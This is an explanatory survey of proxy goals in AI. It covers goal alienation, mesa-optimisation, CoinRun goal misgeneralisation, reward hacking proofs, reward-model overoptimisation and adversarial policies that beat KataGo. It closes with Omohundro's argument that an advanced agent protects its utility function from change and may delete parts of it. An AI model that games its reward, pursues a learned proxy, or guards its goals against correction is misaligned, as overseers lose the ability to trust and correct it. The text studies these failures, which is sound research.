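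Suppose a household robot built this way has the original goal of keeping a house warm and believes that a full log basket leads to a warm house. It derives the goal of keeping the basket full. NARS does not pursue such a goal immediately, because the action might harm something more important. It first adjusts the event's desire-value, a number that combines the influence of all the goals it has considered so far. Only events with a high desire-value become goals it pursues. Because the number doesn't include the reasons behind it, the robot can use it quickly to decide how to treat the basket.

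NARS then processes the derived goal independently of its parent. In an ordinary computer program, by contrast, a subroutine runs as part of the routine that called it and stops when that routine stops. Wang compares the independence of derived goals to what the psychologist Gordon Allport called "functional autonomy" in 1937. Wang uses the term "goal alienation" for cases where a derived goal no longer serves its parent or even obstructs it.

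Wang gives two reasons for letting derived goals become independent. The system lacks the resources to remember where every goal came from and to check this whenever it works on one. A derived goal may also be useful after its parent has become inactive, because other goals may need it or the parent may return. If the owners install gas heating, the robot's full basket of logs no longer helps to warm the house, but the robot may need the logs again in a power cut.

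The drift comes from the beliefs that connect the goals. These beliefs summarise past experience, so they can be wrong or go out of date. The robot adopted the goal of bringing in logs to keep the house warm, but if nobody burns the logs, propping the back door open in January to bring them in makes the house colder. A benign original goal does not prevent this, and Wang concludes that designers must also pay attention to the experience from which the system forms its beliefs.

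Wang also claims that goal alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system. A system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with the originals would, he argues, be no more intelligent than a conventional computer. But some designs fall between these extremes. The robot could store a link from each derived goal to its parent, which takes little memory, and occasionally recheck the goals that take up most of its time. Judging whether the basket still helps keep the house warm takes more work, but the robot could do it sometimes. Wang's argument gives good reason to expect some alienated goals, but it doesn't show that an agent must lose track of all its reasons. He also doesn't think alienation is always bad. People took up many arts and games as means to other ends and now enjoy them for their own sake, and many of the best scientists and athletes care more about the work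 itself than about what it brings them.

NARS selects the proxy through its own inferences, without ever deciding that the log basket should matter for its own sake. The original goal may still be present, but it has no special status. It competes for time and memory with the goals derived from it, and the system continually discards low-priority goals.

The problem is worse if the agent hands the subgoal to another agent. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that wants to save the world and spends much of its time on the subgoal of making money. If it creates a second agent that cares only about money, the second agent might propose plans that look like ordinary ways to make money but would destroy the world to make more. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent could create such a helper by accident, because any search through a rich enough space of programs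 might find one that has goals of its own.

### Proxies that training selects

Machine learning is a search of this kind. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, analysed what happens when it finds a program that pursues a goal. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, θ, until its behaviour scores well on an objective that the programmers specified, O_base. The result may be a collection of rules of thumb with no goal inside. But the network might itself search through possible plans and pick whichever scores highest on some internal objective, O_mesa. If it does this perfectly, the two objectives are related as follows:

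θ* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], over all θ, where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)], over all π.

A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training selects parameters by how well the resulting policy scores on O_base, and the score does not depend on which internal objective produced the policy. Any internal objective that leads to good enough behaviour during training can therefore be selected.

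Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the light. The timing shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But a network that maximises button presses and a network that maximises light will both press the button as often as they can, so training favours neither. If someone later connects the lamp to a different switch, only the network that maximises light will look for the new switch.

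Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might favour the proxy. One is that a proxy saves computation when the network runs. If a proxy reliably leads to the objective, training can build the connection in once, and the network can then spend its computing time on better plans instead of working out what is worth planning for. Their example is human desires. Because children dislike pain, they can avoid stubbing a toe without working out that it slightly lowers their chance of passing on their genes twenty years later. As in the ten-second example, training can favour even an imperfect proxy if it frees enough computation.

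The other reason is that a proxy may take less information to describe. Early humans could not observe DNA, so an innate desire to spread their genes would have required an innate model of what genes are and how everyday actions affect their spread. A desire for food requires much less information, because people can see, smell and taste food. More generally, many more objectives match the intended one in training than match it everywhere, so the simplest objective that matches it in training is probably a proxy.

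These arguments are theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues call the analogy with evolution evocative but do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Evolution shapes the brain only through DNA, which limits how much it can specify, while machine learning sets a network's parameters directly. The pressure towards short descriptions may therefore be weaker in machine learning. Pressure to compute quickly makes networks less likely to search through plans at all, because rules of thumb are faster, but it makes a proxy more likely in any network that does search.

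Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a network may learn proxies first and the intended objective later, if at all. A cleaning robot benefits as soon as it can predict how its actions affect the dust in its vacuum cleaner. Knowing how that dust relates to a clean room helps only once the robot can make those predictions. Until it learns this relationship, it might fill the vacuum cleaner with soil from a potted plant.

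Nobody chooses a proxy that arises through training. The training process includes the ideal goal, or at least the programmers' formal version of it, but the network may not. After training ends, the network's actions no longer depend on that goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

Hubinger and colleagues had no experiment in which a trained agent competently pursued the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first ones. The best known used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. It saw only the pixels on the screen, and it trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of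 which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to use them for a different goal. They produced similar results in three other games.

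| Game | Reward for | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | Yellow line anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
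| Keys and chests | Opening chests, which takes keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The agent in the last game resembles Wang's robot with its log basket. Keys were worth collecting in training because chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. In the test levels the agent needed only half the keys, but it went out of its way to collect them all. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying. In Wang's system, a subgoal persists after its purpose is gone because the system stops tracking the reason for it, whereas this agent may never have represented the reason.

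More varied training often prevented the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more often in the tests. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. So a designer who knows which proxy to worry about can often break its connection with the reward easily, but the variety needed differs from game to game.

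*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent learned to go for the coin without being told its reward on the test levels. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right, then continued learning on the test levels. This is an easier problem than the original one, in which the agent saw no test levels before the test.

The CoinRun agents learned only from one simple game. An agent built on a language model first learns from a large amount of human writing, including a great deal about what people want and why. That could make some proxies less likely and introduce others, so the CoinRun results are poor evidence about which goals such an agent will learn. They do show that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal.

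### Does the network hold the goal it appears to pursue?

One objection is that these experiments measure behaviour, which cannot show which objective a network holds. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a system appears to pursue from the one, if any, that it uses internally to choose its actions. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

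*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an online essay, makes the difficulty more precise. For any pattern of behaviour, someone can write a utility function that gives the highest score to exactly that behaviour. A commenter objected that an agent which always moves from state A to B, from B to C and from C back to A cannot be maximising any utility function, since it would have to prefer each state to the one before. The essay's author replied that the function can score the agent's whole history instead of its current state, and so can reward each move in the cycle. This is correct, but such a function explains nothing. The essay therefore proposes asking how much a goal simplifies the description of an agent's behaviour. A goal greatly simplifies the description of a machine that keeps finding new ways to make paperclips, but it does not simplify the description of a pocket calculator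 at all.

In a related test, Langosco and colleagues compare the probability of an agent's path if the agent was heading for some goal with its probability if the agent was following a fixed rule that has no goal. The possible goals are squares on a grid, so "do exactly what the agent did" is not among them. When a path led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 when a path wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route. But they scripted these paths instead of taking them from trained networks, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

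The CoinRun experiments tested whether the agent was trying to move right or to reach the wall beside which the coin always lay. In levels with a wall that the agent could pass through, it reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. This rules out the wall as the agent's destination and fits the goal of moving right.

The training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which learns a value function and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic directly, using 950 images from the game. It gave much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, its value estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. So the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor it had trained kept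 moving right. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The critic's values are good evidence of a proxy in the strict sense, since they are numbers that the network computes. But the critic only guides training, and the finished agent acts without it. The actor may have some internal representation of getting to the right, or it may just have a large set of reflexes that amount to moving right and jumping over things. Neither the permeable wall nor the critic's values can show which, so the objection is correct on this point. Langosco and colleagues claim only that the agent behaves as though it had a different goal. That may be enough for deciding whether to rely on the agent, but it is not enough for predicting what the agent will do in a situation unlike any of the tests, where a network that plans how to get to the right could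 behave very differently from one that reacts by reflex.

### Adopting a proxy on purpose

An agent can also knowingly adopt a proxy for one job and intend to drop it afterwards. A commenter on *Deadlines and AI theory* called such a proxy a "pragmatic utility function". The commenter did not object to heuristics in general, but warned against using one for "brain surgery", meaning self-modification. Dmytry replied that banning only self-modification would leave a gap, because an AI following a crude measure might build a separate AI that soon outsmarted it.

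Suppose a doctoral student has spent weeks asking whether her argument is any good and has written almost nothing. She decides to judge each day in March by whether she has written 500 words. On 1 April she will read the chapter and return to asking whether the argument works. She chose the word count as a proxy herself, after comparing it with her ideal goal. She still has the ideal goal, although she is not using it during March.

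The arrangement works well if a set date brings her back to her original goal, because the word count cannot affect the date. If she planned instead to continue for as long as things were going well, she would probably judge that by the word count, and would continue after a month of writing a lot but writing badly. An agent that means to drop a proxy therefore needs a stopping rule that does not depend on the proxy, and an intact copy of the goal it will return to.

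Even a good stopping rule may not remove all the goals that the proxy produced. During March the student might join a group that ranks its members by words written, and come to care about her rank. She adopted that goal because it helped with the word count, but it may not disappear on 1 April. To return fully to her ideal goal, she would have to find and reconsider the goals she derived from the proxy, and Wang thinks a limited agent rarely has the resources for that kind of record-keeping.

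## When does pursuing the proxy harm the true objective?

Pursuing a proxy harms the true objective when the agent does worse by that objective than if it had pursued the proxy less hard or not at all. An agent that chooses the option with the highest proxy score usually gets less than the score led it to expect, but this shortfall alone is not harm, since the agent may still do far better than if it had ignored the proxy.

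People use the name Goodhart's law for both outcomes. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about British monetary policy. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant divided the law into four forms, and a university that admits students by exam mark could meet all of them. In the regressional form, luck accounts for part of a high score, so the applicants with the best marks are on average weaker than their marks suggest. In the extremal form, the usual link between measure and goal breaks down at extreme scores. For example, an applicant with perfect marks may have done nothing for two years except practise past papers. In the causal form, somebody raises the measure without changing what it is meant to measure, as when a school marks its own pupils generously. In the adversarial form, other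 people exploit the measure for their own ends, as when a tutor sells model answers for applicants to memorise.

### When the proxy only disappoints

A publisher asks a reader to score manuscripts. Each score is the manuscript's true quality plus an error that depends on the reader's mood. Suppose quality averages 50 and the errors average 0, both have a standard deviation of 10, and both follow independent bell curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for such cases, where X is the true value, Z is the error and x̂ is the score:

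E[X | score = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Both variances are 100 here, so each extra point of score raises expected quality by half a point. A manuscript that scores 80 has an expected quality of 65, and one that scores 90 has an expected quality of 70. The gap between score and expected quality grows from 15 to 20, but the publisher should still take the manuscript that scored 90.

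Under these assumptions, expected quality rises with the score no matter how selective the publisher is, because the fraction at the end of the formula is positive and the same at every score. The agent with ten seconds to choose earned ρ times its proxy score for the same reason. The publisher loses only if she takes the scores at face value, for example by paying the second author what a 90 would be worth. She can avoid this loss by discounting the scores if she knows the two variances.

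### Leaving out something that shares a resource

Designers tend to leave things that are hard to measure out of a proxy. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed an agent whose proxy includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes compete because a shared limit restricts how much of them the world can hold at once.

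Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one path the service might take. I invented the starting point and assumed that no attribute can fall below zero.

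| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the service has spare capacity and gains more from its trade-offs than it gives up, so true utility rises. After the second row, each step that raises the proxy lowers true utility. By the last step, the service gives up one unit each of diversity and well-being to gain 0.07 in each thing it measures. True utility ends lower than it started, even though the proxy score rises at every step.

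The floor of zero limits the damage here, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a floor the damage has no limit. A state counts as acceptable if its utility reaches some chosen level, however low. If some omitted attribute can fall far enough, an agent that pushes its proxy to the limit will end up in an unacceptable state. This is because an agent in the acceptable state with the highest proxy score can still lower an omitted attribute a little, which does not affect the proxy, and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so it and any state that scores higher still must be unacceptable.

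This argument works only if there is a highest-scoring acceptable state, so the theorem requires the set of states that are both feasible and acceptable to be compact. Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are usually enough to ensure this. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises to the limit and that nobody changes the proxy along the way.

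In a real case, the assumption to check is that the attributes compete for resources. A gardener who judges his year by the weight of his tomatoes will neglect his roses if both need the same bed, water or time. If a neighbour looks after the roses, leaving them out of the measure does no harm. But most things people care about take somebody's time or money, so the assumption often holds.

### Errors that are occasionally enormous

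A proxy can include everything that matters and still fail if its errors are occasionally very large. Suppose a program searches house listings for the highest score. The houses' true values follow a standard normal distribution, and 999 listings in 1,000 have accurate scores. The other 1 in 1,000 has a typing error that inflates its score. The sizes of these errors vary so widely that the houses' true values hardly affect which mistyped listing scores highest.

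| Listings searched | Chance that none has a typing error | Average true value of the chosen house |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | About 0 |

Searching 100 listings is better than searching 10, but searching 10,000 is no better than picking a house at random, because the program almost always picks a listing with a typing error.

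Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. An error X has a heavy tail if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is very large. If the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the options with the highest scores are the ones with the largest errors. As the agent raises the minimum score it accepts, the average true value of the options that pass falls back to the average of all options. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the options that pass grows without limit instead.

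"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, since the agent does no worse than if it had chosen at random. But it loses everything milder selection would have gained.

Kwa and colleagues had language models in mind. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, and then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

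D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)).

The penalty is meant to keep the model among responses that the reward model can score accurately, but it may fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could respond as it always has, except that once in 100,000 times it gives a response that the reward model overrates by a million points. This raises its average score by 10. With heavy-tailed errors, the original model already produces such responses occasionally, so producing them slightly more often incurs almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that policies like this exist for any score and any penalty, however strict, but training may not produce them.

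They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They then searched for text that one of the models badly overrated. If a language model produced the best example they found 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results suggest that the errors in such models have light tails. Other rewards may have heavy tails. A trading agent, for example, needs a reward that reflects financial returns, which are known to be heavy-tailed.

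Light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. In an example from the same paper, true values follow a standard normal distribution, but the proxy makes errors only for options whose true value lies between −1 and 1. These errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so the proxy has no overall bias. The very highest scores come from these middling options because true values alone rarely get that high, so even an agent that selects very hard for high scores ends up with options worth at most 1.

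### Could a designer choose a proxy that never misleads?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the course, and universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. They asked whether a designer could choose a proxy for which this sort of thing was impossible. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected true reward and the expected proxy reward of a policy π. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

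J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the proxy and the true objective form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, the pair is unhackable. The proxy omits the kitchen, but switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward never leaves the owner worse off.

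That safety disappears if the robot can randomize its actions. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 and doing nothing else scores 0.9 on both the proxy and the owner's true objective. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true objective, so the proxy favors the option the owner values less. The owner would value the two equally if the robot were certain to clean the attic, but the small chance of failure makes cleaning the kitchen better.

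Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, the only proxies that are never hackable are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and trivial ones that give every policy the same reward. Expected reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often policy π leads to that combination, with later visits counting for less. If we picture policies as points on a map, each reward function is a slope that rises steadily in one direction. Unless two slopes rise in the same direction, someone standing in the middle of the map can always walk uphill on one and downhill on the other. Restricting the agent to policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy does not help, because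 that region of the map still has room to walk in.

If there are only finitely many policies, they are separate points on the map, and there may be no continuous path between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist in this case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition they overlooked, that the policies must not all lie on a single line.

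This definition of hackability is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no learning process would move from one to the other. The publisher's scores put many pairs of manuscripts in the wrong order, and she still did well by following them. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition closer to what people worry about, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. By that standard, the recommender is hackable when the reference policy is the one it started with.

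### How much information would a safe goal need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will reach a terrible result if its designer gives it a fixed, imperfect goal in advance. The paper considers goals that depend only on outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about.

Marklund and colleagues start from two kinds of ignorance. A robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal rearranges the world to suit it, probably with disastrous results for everyone else. Let V₀ be the expected true reward of the best policy that anyone could choose without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Let V̄ be the expected true reward of an agent that knows its environment and optimises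 the best goal anyone could choose without that information, and let σ̄ be the standard deviation of that reward. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where V̄ and σ̄ are close to 0 and V₀ is much higher. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V† that lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

Their main theorem says how much a proxy r̂ must reveal about the true reward r* for an agent that optimises it to reach the threshold:

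I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

I(r*; r̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. D(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. Each outcome has an average probability, over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages.

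A simplified case shows where 1/p comes from. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can reach only some of them. The designer ranks the outcomes without knowing which ones the agent will be able to reach, and the agent then pursues the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. Putting one safe outcome at the top achieves little, since the agent probably can't reach it. The designer needs about 1/p safe outcomes at the top before the agent can expect to reach one of them.

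Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that the designer wants a 90% chance of safety, and that the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach any given outcome. D is about 8.5 bits, so the proxy must contain at least 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte. If that chance is one in a trillion, the minimum is about a terabyte.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other and of what the agent can reach. The first assumption is unrealistic, because anyone who learned that people object to one future in which everybody starves would expect them to object to the others. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The formula is the same, except that p now refers to the group that is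 easiest to reach. They argue that p could remain tiny, because similar outcomes may be reachable in the same circumstances, so grouping them would raise p only slightly.

But the bound is small if even one group of outcomes is easy to reach. If the agent can almost always leave the world roughly as it found it, and people feel much the same about all the outcomes in which it does, then p is close to 1 and the theorem requires only about 9 bits in the example above. A goal that ranked leaving things alone above every drastic change would waste most of what a superintelligent agent could do, but it would avoid the catastrophe. The theorem shows clearly how competence can make an imperfect goal dangerous. It does not show that safe goals need an impractical amount of information, because nobody knows how far real preferences generalise.

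### Curves of true reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as a language model optimises a proxy. Asking people to judge every response would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

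They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes to get higher proxy scores. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. These formulas fitted the gold reward R:

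R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. In the best-of-n formula, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which requires about 1,400 responses. It returns to its starting level when d reaches 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

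Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better position, but it did not over-optimise more. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable agent always does more damage with the same proxy, though it comes from a narrow range of sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

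The publisher's formula cannot explain a fall in true reward, so something beyond ordinary luck caused it. Heavy tails are one possible cause, but Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested. They think it more likely that errors and true value depend on each other, because responses the reward model overrates tend to have features people dislike.

Later methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them well. Correcting for the length of responses did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Both studies measured success by a model's judgements, GPT-4's in the later one, so neither shows directly how people's opinion of the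 responses would have changed.

### The Go players that beat KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network has a policy head, which suggests moves, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses both to choose each move. KataGo learned these estimates by playing against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. When an adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo, so training began with an early version and moved on to stronger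 ones as the adversary improved.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and repeated the attack. The new adversary exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and leave it open to capture. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way. The new adversary lost to human amateurs, however, so it was not a strong Go player in general.

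KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the old adversary, after further training against updated versions of KataGo, found new ways to capture rings, including a larger, oblong one.

| Version of KataGo | Search per move (visits) | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the rule against early passing | None | 100% |
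| 2022, with the rule against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022, without the rule | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Repairing KataGo and giving it more search both made the attacks harder, but neither stopped them. Even 10 million visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players, did not prevent most of the losses.

### How a search finds the errors

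KataGo had trained on a huge number of games without correcting its mistake about rings, probably because neither side in those games had learned to aim for them. The adversary learned to do so because each win reinforced steering towards positions that KataGo misjudged. An estimate that is wrong in one position in a billion will be nearly perfect on average, but an opponent who knows that position can make it come up in most games.

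An agent's own search can also favor errors, even without an opponent. Suppose a chess program compares 1,000 positions, each with a true 50% chance of winning. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 66%. If the program could also reach a position that it correctly rates at 60%, it would almost always choose one that is really worth 50% instead. This happens even though nothing in the program searches for errors, because the program picks the highest of many estimates, which is usually an overestimate.

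Predictions have the same weakness as estimates of value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment, and calls the model exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of some pair of policies. For example, a delivery robot whose map still shows a collapsed bridge will tend to choose routes over it because they look shortest. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, much as Skalse and colleagues proved for rewards. Unlike with rewards, having only finitely many policies doesn't guarantee safety. For agents that plan only a short way ahead, the paper derives a horizon within which the model cannot badly misorder two policies.

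An opponent is more dangerous than the agent's own search because it looks for lost positions that the agent overestimates. The agent's search favors overestimated options whether they are good or bad. The opponent's selection creates the dependence between error and true value that makes even light-tailed errors harmful.

### Why many proxies work well

A critic could reply that people and programs often rely on proxies and mostly do well. Skalse and colleagues accept that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice. They also describe a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately imperfect rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In Gao's experiments, true reward rose before it fell. KataGo's estimates let it beat professional players, even though one trained adversary can beat KataGo.

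The results above help to explain these successes. A proxy whose errors have light tails and do not depend on the true value is safe to optimise hard. A proxy that omits part of the true objective can also be useful for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close to the starting point, raising the proxy raises true utility if the proxy covers the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use and the agent wastes no resources. The recommender's first improvements were of this kind. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information about the true reward can beat V₀ if the agent optimises it gently enough. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

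The piece count in chess has lasted long because it meets several of these conditions. Extra pieces help a player win. Checkmate overrides the count, so the program never gives up a checkmate it has found in order to capture a queen. An opponent can exploit the count by sacrificing a piece, but only if the benefit comes after more moves than the program can search. Every game ends in a result, so programmers soon learn whether the values they gave the pieces are wrong.

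Most of these conditions depend on the agent and its surroundings as well as on the proxy. A program that chose houses by scoring 100 listings at a time could have a long record of good choices, which would give its owner good reason to trust its scores. If she then bought a faster computer and searched 10,000 listings, the same scoring method would choose a listing that scored highest because of a typing error.

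## Would a self-improving agent keep its ideal goal or let a proxy replace it?

A self-improving agent keeps changing the conditions that made its proxies reliable. Each time it makes itself faster or better at searching, it is like the house-buyer with the new computer, and a score that worked well last month may become unreliable. It can notice this only if it has kept its ideal goal to compare the score with.

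In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost any advanced AI would protect its utility function from change. Suppose an agent that loves books considers changing its program so that it would want to burn them. It judges the change by its present utility function, under which a future full of burnt books is terrible, so it rejects the change. Because a new program affects everything the agent does afterwards, even a slight shift in its goal could make the future much worse by its present standards. Omohundro concludes that such agents will study their own workings closely before rewriting anything, and will make explicit any goals that their programmers left implicit in the code, so that later versions will pursue them.

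In a talk on the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function is physically stored in the world. One exception is a utility function that refers to itself. If an agent's utility is how long its stored utility function has the value zero, it does best by overwriting that function with zero. Omohundro thinks nobody is likely to want such an agent.

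Another exception is an agent whose utility function takes up a lot of memory, which might delete parts that it expects never to use. Suppose a warehouse robot's function includes a long section on the treatment of animals. Deleting the section would free memory worth 2 units of utility a year. The robot puts the chance of an animal getting in at 1% a year, and without the section it would then do 50 units of harm. The expected loss is half a unit a year, so the robot gains by deleting the section, even though it counts harm to animals in full when it decides. After the deletion, it would no longer count any harm it did to an animal as a loss.

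Omohundro thought this exception was unlikely to matter much. But for a bounded agent, the time needed to evaluate a goal is usually a bigger problem than the memory needed to store it. The robot's reasoning applies equally to a section it simplifies to save time.

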